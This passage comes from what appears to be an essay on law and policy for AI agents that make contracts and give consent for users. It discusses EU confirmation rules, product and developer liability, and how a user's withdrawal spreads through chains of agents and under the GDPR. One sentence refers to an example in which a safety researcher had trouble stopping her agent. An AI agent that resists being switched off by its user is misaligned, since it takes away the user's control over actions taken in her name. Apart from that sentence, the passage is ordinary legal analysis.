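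Even if a user has waived confirmation, the agent would have to get it when its provider is paid for proposing the contract or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, and it would have to disclose the payment or conflict. If Ana had told her agent never to bother her, it would still have to ask before enrolling her with a clinic that pays its developer a commission. This is sensible, since a user who waives confirmation usually trusts the agent to choose for her benefit.

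The proposal would also help with subscriptions. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) lists clear reminders before a free trial turns into a paid plan, and Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that digital contracts would become easier to cancel. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

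Article 26 is about contracts, so it gives Ana much less protection for requests (b) and (d). Even if she asked to confirm every contract, her agent could still agree to share her recordings unless the developer also applied her choice to other kinds of consent.

### When the developer has to pay

Article 26 does not cover financial services, but mistakes with money are an obvious reason to sue an agent's developer. At a banking industry event on 18 November, a top New York state enforcement attorney warned that an agent's terms of service might not fully shield its makers from litigation if it mishandles users' funds (Hill 2026, Law360). The attorney suggested product liability claims as one option for consumers.

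This was a warning, not a ruling, and it concerned funds rather than consent. Product liability is also limited here, because American courts often refuse such claims when a defective product has caused only financial loss. A patient injured by the device would have a more conventional case than one whose agent bought her the wrong subscription.

As *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, can count as a product for no-fault liability. An injured person then has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can't exclude this liability in its terms. The new rules cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

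But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't make developers strictly liable for purely financial loss or for a breach of privacy alone, which are probably the harms that agents' mistakes cause most often. If Ana's agent enrolled her in the trial and the device burned her scalp, she might have a claim against the agent's developer, provided she could show that the agent was defective and had caused the injury. If the agent sent her recordings to an advertiser, she would have to rely on data protection law or her contract.

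The clinic may want compensation too, since it has no representative to sue if the agent's act doesn't bind Ana. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists suppliers' liability to third parties among the subjects of its model rules. Such a rule could let the clinic claim from the supplier without making Ana pay for a contract she never authorised. The supplier could spread the cost over all its customers or insure against it.

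There is also an economic reason to put some of the loss on developers. Zhang and Xu argue that an agent's provider will invest too little in safety if it doesn't bear all the costs its product imposes on others. Suppose one in every 1,000 purchases an agent makes is unwanted, and each unwanted purchase costs €200 on average. That is an average loss of €0.20 per purchase. A check that prevents half of these mistakes saves €0.10 per purchase, so it is worth having if it costs the developer €0.05 per purchase. But a developer that bears none of the loss saves nothing by adding the check, unless customers notice the mistakes and leave. It would have to bear at least half of the loss for the check to pay for itself.

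These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out users. If developers paid for every unwanted purchase, Ana would have less reason to word her instructions carefully, and she would be tempted to call a purchase unwanted once she regretted it. Tang and Staudenmayer both warn that heavy liability could discourage innovation. Developers could reasonably ask to pay only when the agent ignored an instruction or malfunctioned, not when it made a choice the user had left to it.

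Even then, Ana may not know whom to blame. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that one agent may combine a model, plugins, stored memories and sub-agents from different companies. The log that shows where the error happened may belong to a company she has never dealt with. Better logs would help her find out which company mishandled her records, but she would have to let more companies keep records about her, including intimate details about her sleep and health.

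### How far a withdrawal reaches

Suppose Ana switches her agent off. This ends its authority to act for her from now on, but it doesn't withdraw the consents the agent already gave, just as dismissing a secretary doesn't cancel the letters the secretary has sent. The clinic still has a signed form that permits it to share her recordings, and its partners still have copies.

The user may have trouble stopping the agent, as the safety researcher in Yan's example did, so she needs a control separate from the agent that can cut off its access to her accounts.

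When a user withdraws permission and her agent stops, other agents may keep working. Suppose her agent passed her paperwork to an agent that specialises in medical forms, which passed part of it to an insurance agent. If each checks once an hour whether the agent above it still has authority, news of the withdrawal could take almost an hour to reach the forms agent and almost two to reach the insurance agent. An agent that checks only when it receives a task may finish the task without learning that she has withdrawn permission.

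*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design that would shorten the delay. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and would check each request against the customer's current authorisation before deciding on it. If she withdrew her authority, the withdrawal would take effect through the agent's credential, so she wouldn't have to contact the organisation's support desk. The clinic would then refuse the agent's next request even if the agent hadn't been notified. Zhang and Xu likewise include revocability in their definition of the user's right to delegate, and would not protect an agent that continues after its user has revoked its authority.

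Cancelling a credential stops new requests but doesn't recover data already shared. In the same design, data that an organisation returns to the agent carry a licence stating how the recipient may use them. The clinic could label Ana's recordings similarly before sharing them. The label would tell an honest partner what it may do with the recordings, but a dishonest one could copy them without the label.

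The GDPR gives her a slower route. She can withdraw her consent directly with the clinic and, if it has no other legal ground for keeping the data, ask it to erase them. The clinic must then tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it must name those recipients if she asks. Data used for scientific research are exempt if erasing them would seriously impair the research, so a university might be able to keep her recordings.

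All this depends on the clinic knowing who has the data. If its partners passed the data to their own partners, or used it to train a model, the clinic may not be able to trace every recipient or undo every use. A clinic that had kept no list of recipients could not carry out her withdrawal, and shouldn't have told her agent that she could withdraw at any time.

The recipients' moral position also depends on whether Ana validly consented to the sharing. If she did, a laboratory that used her recordings before it heard of her withdrawal did her no wrong. If her agent consented without authority, the laboratory never had permission to use them, even if it acted honestly. It should stop in both cases when it hears from her, but she has a complaint about its earlier use only in the second. Even then, she may have nobody to compensate her, since the laboratory was blameless and the agent's supplier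 isn't liable for a breach of privacy alone under the product liability rules.
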